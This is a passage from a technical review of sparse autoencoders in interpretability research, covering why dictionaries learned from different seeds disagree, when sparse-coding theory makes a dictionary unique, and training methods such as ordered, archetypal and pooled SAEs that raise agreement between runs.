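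Two runs' latents would not be interchangeable even if they spanned exactly the same subspace. In the plane, a vector at 60 degrees activates two of run A's latents, at 0 and 120 degrees, but only one of run B's. Removing A's latent at 0 degrees leaves a vector at 120 degrees, and rescaling B's one active latent cannot produce that vector. This may be one reason Li's weighted combinations of latents from another seed rescued so few of the failed matches.

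Gerasimov and colleagues say that the shared subspace is one mechanism that can cause seed dependence, but that their results do not prove it accounts for every unstable latent. Their artificial data show that the mechanism is sufficient, and their GPT-2 measurements are consistent with it. But a latent that mixes unrelated word fragments could also lie within the recurring subspace without being an alternative axis for anything the model represents there. Distinguishing the two cases would require checking whether the unstable latents of two runs together reconstruct the same part of the activation on each token.

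## When theory says a dictionary is unique

In the plane example, two runs with differently placed latents had the same loss, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. Mathematicians who study sparse coding have proved that this cannot happen under certain conditions. The dictionary is then identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it except for the order of the latents and the scale and sign of their directions. Trained SAEs fail several of these conditions, and even a unique dictionary could misdescribe the model.

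### Spark and mutual coherence

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation vector may have more than one sparse code. Take three latents whose directions have length one and lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (0.5,\ 0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad a_1 + a_3 = a_2$$

The vector $a_2$ has two codes with at most two active latents, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A sparsity penalty would favour the one with a single active latent, but a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has no such penalty. Other vectors have two codes with the same number of active latents, such as $a_1 + a_2$, which also equals $2a_1 + a_3$. Requiring activations to be positive rules out none of these codes, since their nonzero activations are already positive.

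If two codes with at most *k* active latents produce the same vector, their difference is a combination of at most 2*k* latents that adds up to zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of latents for which such a combination exists. Every code with at most *k* active latents is therefore unique exactly when

$$\text{spark} > 2k$$

The three latents above have a spark of 3, so codes with one active latent are unique and codes with two are not. In *n* dimensions, any *n* + 1 vectors have a combination that sums to zero, so the spark is at most *n* + 1. Random directions reach this maximum with probability one. By this criterion, 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would give unique codes for any *k* up to 384.

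Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that the problem is NP-hard and that practitioners use simpler substitutes. One is the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two latents. Suppose *s* latents add up to zero with strengths $z_1, \dots, z_s$, and $z_1$ is the largest in size. The dot product of the sum with the first latent's direction is also zero, so

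$$|z_1| \le \mu\,(|z_2| + \dots + |z_s|) \le \mu\,(s-1)\,|z_1|$$

and *s* must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. Codes are therefore unique if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. Wang and colleagues give the condition as $(k-1)\mu < 1$, which is too weak. The three latents above have a coherence of 0.5 and pass that test at *k* = 2, although their codes are not unique.

A coherence bound cannot show that a typical SAE's dictionary is unique. At *k* = 64, the bound requires every pair of latents to have a cosine below 1/127, or about 0.008, but among any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions at least one pair has a cosine of 0.035 or more.

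### The Hillar and Sommer theorem

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, and sparse data can determine both. If each activation vector uses two latents, it lies in the plane they span. Vectors that use latents 1 and 2 fill one plane, and vectors that use latents 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of latent 1. Another dictionary that reconstructs the same vectors with two latents each has to reproduce the planes, so it needs a latent along the same line.

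Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer turned this idea into a theorem in 2015. In the version that Song and colleagues adapt to SAEs, the width *m* and the sparsity *k* are fixed, and there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

codes, each with at most *k* active latents, that suffices to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and both reconstruct the *N* resulting vectors exactly with *k*-sparse codes, they are the same apart from order and scaling.

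The count comes from a pigeonhole argument. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ groups of *k* active latents, and the set contains $k\binom{m}{k}$ codes for each group. The other dictionary has the same number of groups, so at least *k* of the codes for any one group must fall into a single group there. That is enough to show that the two groups span the same subspace.

| Width *m* | *k* | Possible groups | Sufficient number of samples |
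|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 560 | 940,800 |
| 16,384 | 64 | about 4 × 10^180 | about 10^363 |

SAE training uses around 10^9 or 10^10 tokens, so the theorem provides no guarantee at realistic sizes. This doesn't show that SAEs have too little data, because *N* samples are sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16 latents on artificial data with 16 true features in eight dimensions, three of them present in each sample. With 50,000 samples, about a nineteenth of the count in the table, the SAEs matched the true features at an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

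### Whether trained SAEs meet the conditions

Song and colleagues list what a TopK SAE would need for the theorem to apply:

- exactly *k*-sparse codes
- a reconstruction error of zero or nearly zero
- an encoder that recovers the codes
- data that cover the set of codes in the theorem

**Exact sparsity** holds for TopK by construction. The other types of SAE use different numbers of latents on different tokens, and Song and colleagues think extending the guarantee to them would need new techniques.

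The assumption of **near-zero error** does not hold. The TopK dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with *k* = 64 leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. Errors of this size matter because the spark condition can hold even when latents are almost linearly dependent. If we tilt $a_2$ out of the plane by 0.01, the three latents become independent and every code is unique. But the codes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) produce vectors only 0.01 apart, far too close for an SAE with this much error to distinguish.

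**Recovery of the codes** means that if we build an activation vector from any *k*-sparse code and encode it, we get the same code back. Song and colleagues prove that this requires the dictionary to have a spark above 2*k*. Otherwise, two different *k*-sparse codes could produce the same vector, and the encoder could return only one of them.

An ordinary SAE cannot meet this condition exactly if it has more latents than dimensions and *k* is at least 2. Suppose latent *i* is active at strength 1 and latent *j* at strength *t*. The encoder's output for latent *i* must stay at 1 for any *t*, so the encoder row of *i* must be perpendicular to the decoder direction of *j*. This must hold for every pair, which requires at least as many dimensions as latents.

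The round trip can also fail to hold even approximately. Suppose 64 of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions are active at strength 1, and the encoder computes each latent as the dot product of the input with that latent's direction. Interference gives each value a standard deviation of about 0.29. Active latents average about 1 and inactive ones about 0, but there are so many inactive latents that they produce about 21 of the 64 highest values. A trained encoder probably does better on the combinations that occur in its data. Random directions satisfy the spark condition, so the round trip is a much stronger requirement than the theorem's.

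To derive the round trip from zero training error, Song and colleagues also assume **data coverage**, meaning that every *k*-sparse code occurs somewhere in the training data. Nobody can check this condition, and no finite dataset can meet it because strengths vary continuously. They therefore treat a high PW-MCC (the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching) on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not a formal guarantee.

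### Too many latents or too few

The theorem does not cover the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained with more or fewer latents than there were true features, for a different reason in each case.

With 160 latents for 80 features, the dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other because they contained several close copies of many features. A dictionary with two identical latents has a spark of 2, so it violates the spark condition for every *k*. One run might assign three latents to feature A and one to feature B, while another run does the reverse. All eight latents are then correct, but one-to-one matching leaves two latents in each run without a good partner.

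Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 arises because the score against the true features averages the 80 best pairs, while the score between runs averages all 160 latents. Two runs that scored 0.95 against each other on 80 latents and 0.59 on the 80 spare ones would average 0.77.

An SAE with 80 latents for 800 features is too narrow to reconstruct the data accurately, so the theorem does not apply to that case, where the two scores were 0.75 and 0.60. The 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks, because the score was 0.74 in a version of the experiment with 20-dimensional vectors, and a random direction in 20 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 others.

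Runs can also agree more with each other without recovering the true features any better. When Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into 100 groups and drew each input from a single group, the score between runs rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while the score against the true features stayed near 0.74.

They expect both problems to occur within one real dictionary, with spare latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones. Their 800-feature data do not show this, because even the 80 most common features received only about 36 latents in total.

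### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Two runs could learn the same dictionary and still encode the same token differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore calls an SAE nearly identifiable only if independent runs produce almost the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign.

Even with a fixed dictionary, identical reconstructions do not guarantee that the same latents are active. Suppose *k* = 2 and four latents lie in a plane at 0, 27, 63 and 90 degrees. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the outer two latents at strength 1, and also the sum of the inner two at about 0.75. An encoder could use the outer pair for every input or the inner pair for every input, with identical reconstructions. The general proof extends this to any *k* by placing all latents in a subspace of *k* dimensions.

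This is an existence result, so the proof only has to construct one dictionary with the problem. A GPT-2 SAE with *k* = 64 would resemble that dictionary only if all its latents lay in 64 dimensions, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that even unstable latents occupy several hundred. The theorem is good evidence that researchers should measure agreement between codes separately, but not that ordinary SAEs are "highly unstable", as the paper's abstract puts it.

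For a positive result, Nelson and colleagues start from the restricted isometry property, a classical condition that works like a graded version of spark. It requires that for every sparse code *z*,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

where *D* is the dictionary. A small $\delta$ means that any small group of latents is nearly perpendicular. The latents at 0, 60 and 120 degrees fail completely, because the code (1, −1, 1) gives the zero vector. Checking every group is impossible for a wide dictionary, so the researchers check only groups that the data produce, namely all the latents active on either of two observed tokens.

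Their theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet these conditions:

1. The restricted isometry property holds on the observed groups, with $\delta$ below 1.
2. For every latent, there are two tokens that share that latent and no other. For any two latents, there are also two tokens that share none, each using one of the pair.
3. The reconstruction error is below a small bound on every token.
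4. The strengths of the active latents vary enough.
5. The activations are bounded, and each code has the best possible strengths for its chosen latents.

The second condition fails in some ordinary situations. If one latent is active on every token, no two tokens can share only some other latent. The condition also fails if an SAE has accurate latents for both "starts with S" and "short", since any two tokens that share the "short" latent also share the "starts with S" latent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a dictionary that represents such a hierarchy without absorption.

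The bound on the error is very strict. It is

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the strengths are. For random directions in 768 dimensions with *k* = 40, $\delta$ is about 0.75 on a group of 80 latents. The error may then be at most 0.001 times $\zeta$. Even with a generous $\zeta$ of 1, this is about 400 times smaller than the typical error of the TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, which is about 0.41 on activations of length one. Real SAEs are therefore far outside the range the theorem covers, although they may still agree for reasons it does not capture.

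Nelson and colleagues also estimate how close a trained dictionary comes to the isometry condition. For each latent in a group of 80, they sum its squared cosines with the other 79, then average over the group. Random directions would score 79/768, or 0.10. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia score 0.18, so latents that compete for the same token overlap more than random ones. But the theorem depends on the worst deviation in a group, so a low average does not guarantee a small $\delta$.

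After the paper was accepted, the researchers formalized the proof in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer, and found that one assumption was too weak. It guaranteed a varied batch of tokens that use the same latents in the first SAE, but the proof needs a batch whose tokens also share a set of latents in the second. The corrected version assumes that the strengths for each group of latents fill a region of nonzero volume.

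### What an optimal dictionary looks like

The uniqueness theorems assume perfect or nearly perfect reconstruction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead asks what properties a dictionary must have, on any data, when no small change can lower the loss. The analysis covers the L1 loss with positive activations and unit-length decoder directions, and assumes an ideal encoder that finds the best code for every token.

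For two latents, the main condition works as follows. Take all tokens on which latent 1 is inactive, and for each one compute

$$\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1$$

where $z_2$ is the activation of latent 2 and $\bar z_2$ is its average over all tokens. If $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, then $-c$ has to lie between the lowest and highest of these values. For more latents, Dorrell replaces the interval with a region in many dimensions.

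Independent sparse features easily satisfy this condition. When latent 1 is inactive, latent 2 is sometimes inactive too, which gives a value of −1, and sometimes at least twice its average, which gives a value of 1 or more. Every possible cosine lies between −1 and 1.

A strict hierarchy fails this condition. If latent 1 responds to every word that starts with S and latent 2 only to "short", then latent 2 is inactive whenever latent 1 is. The value is −1 on every token where latent 1 is inactive, so the cosine would have to be exactly 1. The two latents would then have the same direction, which defeats the purpose of having both. A dictionary with a separate, accurate latent for each level is therefore not even a local optimum of this loss.

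This strengthens the case that absorption comes from the loss. Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption lowers the penalty in particular examples, and Dorrell's condition rules out the alternative for any strict hierarchy. The condition also fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that the general latent sometimes stayed active alongside the specific one, as long as the general latent switched off on some of those inputs. The result does not transfer directly to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

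Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Many different dictionaries could meet them on the same data, so they can't be used to tell how many optima there are. Trained SAEs meet the conditions on their own training data and fail them more often on datasets that differ from it, which suggests that training gets reasonably close to a local optimum.

Bad local optima also disappear when a dictionary is wide enough. Dorrell rewrites the loss in terms of how similar the codes of each pair of tokens are, which does not depend on the order of the latents. For *N* tokens, this version of the problem is convex, so every local optimum is global, if the dictionary has at least *N*(*N* + 1)/2 latents. Ten thousand tokens would require about 50 million latents. As dictionaries approach this width, their latents keep splitting until every distinct direction in the data has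 its own latent, so the best solution lists the data instead of the model's features.

### Three causes of disagreement

When two seeds produce different dictionaries, there are three possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Several dictionaries may share the lowest possible loss, as with the rotated latents in a plane or with duplicate latents. Better training cannot then determine which one is learned, and only a different loss or different data would favour one of them.

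**Training can stop at different optima because the loss is not convex.** If the data consist of two perpendicular features, the dictionaries ($f_1$, $f_2$) and ($f_2$, $f_1$) are both perfect. In their average, both latents point 45 degrees away from each feature, so neither feature can be reconstructed well with one latent. Training may end in a poor solution between such points, for example with two latents on one feature and none on the other. The loss is then higher than the best achievable value and may differ between runs.

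One common loss fixes the length of every decoder direction at one, while another multiplies each activation's penalty by the length of its direction. Dorrell shows that the two losses have the same optima up to scaling. If they produce different dictionaries in practice, the difference must come from the search for an optimum or from the encoder.

**The encoder may be too simple.** An SAE's encoder computes one linear projection of its input per latent, then selects from the results. Shi and colleagues review theory showing that a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows almost with the square of the number of active features. For 64 active features, that would be roughly 4,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, while GPT-2 has 768. For algorithms that search for the best sparse code, the required number of dimensions grows only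 about linearly with the number of active features.

Nelson and colleagues separate the encoder's effect from the other two causes by replacing the encoder. They compute new codes for the trained dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds one latent at a time and readjusts the strengths after each step. They measure the overlap of active latents between runs as the number active in both divided by the number active in either. All their SAEs have 4,096 latents and *k* = 40.

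| Data and SAE | Mean cosine of matched latents | Overlap with the SAE's encoder | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Artificial, negative activations allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Artificial, also with a multistep encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M, negative activations allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
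| Pythia-160M, also with a multistep encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The artificial data contain 4,096 concepts whose strengths can be negative. An ordinary TopK SAE would need two opposite latents for each concept, so it has only half the latents it needs and scores low because it is too narrow. When activations can be negative, the dictionaries agree well and matching pursuit finds nearly the same codes with both, but the SAE's own encoder does not, so the encoder is clearly the cause of the remaining disagreement. A multistep encoder, which repeats its encoding step five times and corrects for the latents it has already chosen, removes this disagreement. The SAEs with this encoder also had a penalty that keeps competing latents apart, but the penalty alone made almost no difference on these data.

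On Pythia, the encoder is not the main obstacle to agreement between seeds. The multistep version has the lowest reconstruction error of all the variants but agrees less between seeds than the simpler ones, and matching pursuit does not improve the overlap. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main remaining obstacle. Their results fit a non-unique optimum equally well, since many equally good dictionaries would also produce low error and disagreement between seeds.

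Comparing the final losses of two runs would help explain why their dictionaries differ. If one run ends with a clearly higher loss, its search stopped too early. If the losses are equal, we could match the latents of the two runs and gradually blend one dictionary into the other. If the loss stays flat along the way, the runs would lie in one connected region of equally good solutions. If it rises in between, they would be separate optima, which could be equally good or equally poor.

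### What uniqueness would leave open

Even if an SAE met every condition and all seeds produced the same dictionary, we would still have one dictionary for each width and *k*, because the theorems take both as given. The general base64 latent and the pair that replaces it can each be part of the unique optimum at their own width, and we could not tell from the theorems or seed tests which corresponds to the model's features.

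The theorems also assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such assumptions can rarely be verified, and that most guarantees fail under even mild violations. They study what can still be recovered when the observed variables are an unknown nonlinear function of hidden variables. Given two groups of observed variables, for example, one can separate the hidden variables that influence both groups from those that influence only one. Their theory requires the function to be smooth and one-to-one, so there cannot be more hidden variables than observed ones, and the theory does not cover superposition.

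Even if the activations are sparse sums, a unique dictionary describes only the activations, not what later layers do with them. As in the base64 example, models with different features can produce the same activation vectors and therefore have the same best dictionary. Song and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a true dictionary requires further assumptions about how the data arise. Nelson and colleagues similarly distinguish agreement between runs from recovery of the true concepts, and treat agreement as a prerequisite for recovery.

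They also argue that if two SAEs reveal two different candidate mechanisms, the mechanisms cannot both be correct. This holds if we claim that each latent is a step in the model's computation, but not if we only claim that the latents describe the activations, because two sets of latents that span the same plane can both describe it accurately.

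## Training methods that make dictionaries agree

If many dictionaries fit a model's activations about equally well, researchers can make runs agree by changing the training to favour one of them. They have tried ordering the latents, penalising large weights, tying latents to the data, training several SAEs together, and combining separate runs. These methods usually increase agreement, but with somewhat worse reconstruction, lower coverage or more computing power. It is harder to tell whether the shared dictionary is any closer to the model's own features.

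### An order on the latents

Reordering the latents of an ordinary SAE leaves its loss unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs remove part of this freedom by nesting a few groups of latents, and Wang and colleagues remove the rest by treating every latent as its own group. Their Ordered SAE keeps the strongest latents on each token, as TopK does, and then minimises

$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} p_\ell\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell\rVert^2$$

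Here $K$ is the width, $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first $\ell$, and $p_\ell$ is the weight of that reconstruction. The first latent contributes to every term and the last to only one, so training puts the most useful latents first.

Wang and colleagues claim to prove that, if the data are exact sparse sums of features and the dictionary meets the spark condition, the best solution is the true dictionary in order of frequency. The theorem is false as stated. In one counterexample, two features of strength 1 have directions 60 degrees apart, each is present alone on half of the inputs, and only one latent may be active per input. The true dictionary has no error with both latents but misses half of the inputs with only the first, so its loss is $0.5\,p_1$, where $p_1$ is the weight on the error with only the first latent. A dictionary whose first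 latent points midway between the two features and is active on every input has an error of 0.25 with one latent or two, so its loss is 0.25 for any $p_1$. When $p_1$ is 0.6, this is lower than the true dictionary's loss of 0.30. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found this kind of hedging in the smallest group of Matryoshka SAEs.

The method still did well on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others:

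| SAE | Similarity between seeds | Similarity to the true features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.007 |

The TopK runs resemble each other more than they resemble the true features, so some of their agreement comes from shared mistakes. The ordered SAEs are much closer to the true features. Their low error surprised Wang and colleagues because ordering restricts the solution. In a second experiment, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs matched the true features about as well as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs did but had a higher error.

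The gain is smaller in language models. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The order of latents in ordered SAEs was similar across seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8, but average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower than for either kind of Matryoshka SAE. Ordered SAEs agreed more than random-group Matryoshka SAEs only up to somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and on Pythia-70M only up to about 128. They also reconstructed slightly worse on Gemma, so the comparison uses checkpoints with similar losses.

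Sharing an initialization can inflate agreement between dictionaries. On Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs with the same seed reached a similarity of about 0.8 despite training on different text collections. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting directions.

### Penalties on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty to the loss on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. If the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty affects only the encoder, where it tends to eliminate latents that contribute little. The gains on handwritten digits carried over to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35% at every *k* from 40 to 320.

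With the penalty, most of the dictionary's latents died, leaving only 1,699 alive at *k* = 40. If 35% of those are shared, that is about 600, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable width, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones. They left that comparison to future work.

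They did check the latents against the model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model wrote text. A language model then judged whether the text had moved towards the concept in the latent's description. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But they left out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because these had no valid description, whereas every latent from the ordinary SAE had one. If we count the missing latents as failures, the rate falls to 8.0%. The penalised SAE's latents that have descriptions are probably better for steering, but the evidence for an improvement across the whole dictionary is weak.

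### Directions tied to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where a latent can point. They work with vision models and first summarise the activations as 32,000 centroids, using k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into groups and returns each group's average. The decoder directions are then

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $C$ are the centroids. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of centroids. The correction $\Lambda$ lets each latent move at most a distance $\delta$ from its average.

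On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, matched latents in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.3% and 89.5%.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the agreement between runs to their initialization. Every run uses the same centroids, and $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so all runs begin with identical decoders. They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start with different decoders become more similar during training. Only stabilization shows that the data constrain the dictionary.

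To separate the constraint from the start, they removed the constraint and kept the start. The table converts their cosine distances into similarities:

| Training | DINOv2, similarity | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia-160M, similarity | Pythia-160M, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
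| TopK, started from the centroids | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the centroids agrees more between runs than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs better. The archetypal constraint therefore isn't needed for the agreement, and on the language model it makes reconstruction much worse. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

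Brzozowski and Chung then trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts but with the same centroids. Over 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations, the average cosine distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart fell from 0.88 to 0.35. For TopK SAEs with random starts it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

Measuring similarity with cosine may also have inflated the original scores. Activations often have a large mean, which pulls all the centroids towards one direction. On DINOv2, the average cosine between two centroids was 0.298 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

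This critique has limits. The image experiment used one class of pictures (rabbits), and the text experiment used one layer of a small model. Neither experiment varied the settings of the archetypal method. The critique also does not address two tests by Fel and colleagues that need only one run.

One test measures how closely some latent aligns with each row of an image classifier's final layer, since the model is known to use these directions to classify images. With 32,000 latents and $\delta = 1$, archetypal SAEs had an average alignment of 0.62 on a ResNet model and 0.50 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.31 and 0.29 for TopK. In the second test, each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the score was the accuracy of the best single latent at detecting an object. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs scored 0.94 and TopK 0.81. Always answering "absent" would score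 between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks.

Archetypal SAEs have the most direct evidence of any method here that they find directions a model uses. But the centroids may already lie close to the classifier's directions, because images of one class tend to have similar activations. Running both tests on the untrained centroids, and on TopK SAEs initialized from them, would show how much the constraint adds.

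### Joint training and ensembles

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs in parallel and encourage them to learn similar latents, a method they call mutual feature regularization. They use it because they found that latents learned by several SAEs are more likely to correlate with features of the input. On artificial data with known features, the method helped SAEs find those features.

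Joint training also improved reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2 Small and 7% on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. An extra constraint cannot lower the best achievable reconstruction error, so if width and sparsity were the same, ordinary training must have been stopping at poor solutions that joint training avoided.

Agreement between SAEs trained together is weak evidence of anything, because the loss directly rewards it. In the plane example, where three latents could sit at any rotation, two jointly trained SAEs would converge to the same rotation, but another pair would probably converge to a different one. Comparing SAEs from separate joint runs is therefore more informative.

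Ensembles accept the disagreement and use it. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs that differ only in their starting weights, a method they call naive bagging:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{x}^{(j)}$$

Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between runs. If two SAEs have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5, the average has three quarters of the squared error of either one.

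Averaging the outputs of $J$ SAEs is equivalent to using one SAE with $J$ times as many latents, each contributing $1/J$ of its usual amount, so a feature that every run found is present $J$ times. Two ensembles would also agree more than two single SAEs, because each latent has more candidates to match. Based on the nine SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, ensembles of eight would match about 65% of their latents, compared with 42% for single SAEs, but with eight times the width and about eight times as many active latents per token. Ensembles cover more of the features that different runs find, but they don't identify which latents belong to the model.

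### A dictionary of recurring latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also start from separate runs, but keep only the latents that recur. Their procedure on GPT-2 has five steps:

1. Train several source SAEs with different seeds, each with 16,384 latents.
2. Go through all their latents in order, and add a latent to a pool only if its cosine with every latent already there is below 0.7.
3. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance probability from the source SAEs.
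4. Build a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
5. Tune the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new dictionary explained nearly the same amount of variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. A dictionary built from the least probable latents did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. The share of unstable latents in the main version fell as the number of source SAEs grew, and was already small with a modest number.

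The new dictionary also did about as well on SAEBench:

| Test | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Written descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

None of these differences means much, because Chanin's audit found the last two tests unreliable and one-latent probing too noisy to detect such a small gap. The results suggest pooling does little harm.

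Gerasimov and colleagues examined other ways of raising stability, but these lowered explained variance. One was a loss that gives more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so the researchers thought these latents might lie along such directions. The loss could reduce instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

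Pooling avoids this trade-off by using more computing power. Ten source SAEs are trained on 10 billion tokens in total. A single run on the same number of tokens would remove fewer unstable latents, because their share levels off as training continues.

The second step can also discard useful detail. In the base64 example, the letter and digit latents have a cosine of 0.72, so the pool would keep whichever came first and drop the other, even if both recurred in every run. Crowded latents recur more often than isolated ones, so the rule may remove some of the most reproducible latents. The brief tuning could recover some of their contribution.

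### What enforced agreement can show

Two runs with the same seed and data would learn practically the same dictionary, but nobody would take their agreement as evidence about the model. A training constraint can also make runs agree regardless of what the model does, and this is harder to notice. Suppose we add a small reward for any latent that points along the first coordinate axis of the plane. Every run would then place its latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Reconstruction and sparsity would be as good as before and PW-MCC would be perfect, but the model might use directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, or no fixed directions at all.

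Agreement under a constraint therefore needs a check against something other than a second run. The methods differ in how far their tests provide one:

| Method | Where researchers tested it | Check beyond another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered SAE | Artificial data, Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-70M | True features, in artificial data only |
| Weight penalty | Handwritten digits, Pythia-70M | Steering the model's text |
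| Archetypal SAE | Vision models, later Pythia-160M | Classifier directions and known objects in images |
| Mutual feature regularization | Artificial data, brain recordings, GPT-2 Small | True features, in artificial data only |
| Pooled latents | GPT-2 | SAEBench tests |

Tests on artificial data show that a method can find features when the data consist of sparse sums, but it is uncertain whether a real model's data do. Steering and classifier directions provide evidence about the model itself, but each covers only a small part of a dictionary.

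Agreement found by pooling is better evidence about the model than agreement produced by an added constraint, because pooling selects latents that independent runs have already found. The control with random weights also suggests that this recurrence depends on something the model learned. But selecting recurring latents cannot correct an error that every run makes, such as absorption or the mixing of correlated features at low L0, and would tend to favour the latents that result from it.

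Despite these doubts, reproducibility is useful even when it is not evidence about the model. Song and colleagues point out that researchers share dictionaries and their written descriptions across projects, and use individual latents to steer models, remove biases or erase knowledge. If another seed would have produced different latents, conclusions from such work may depend on the seed. A convention can solve part of this problem even if it is arbitrary, as the choice of Greenwich for zero longitude makes maps easier to compare.

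Sharing one set of weights also partly solves the problem of disagreement between seeds, since everyone who downloads a Gemma Scope dictionary gets the same latents. Agreement between runs matters more when someone has to train a new dictionary, for instance on a new version of the model, or wants to check a finding without relying on the original dictionary. Song and colleagues accept that consistency does not replace tests of faithfulness, since a highly consistent dictionary can still yield plausible explanations that misdescribe the model.

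The random-weights control could help identify the source of agreement for any of these methods. If a method produces as much agreement on an untrained network as on a trained one, the agreement probably comes from the method. Archetypal SAEs with shared centroids would very likely agree as much on an untrained network, because their decoders start out identical whatever the network has learned.
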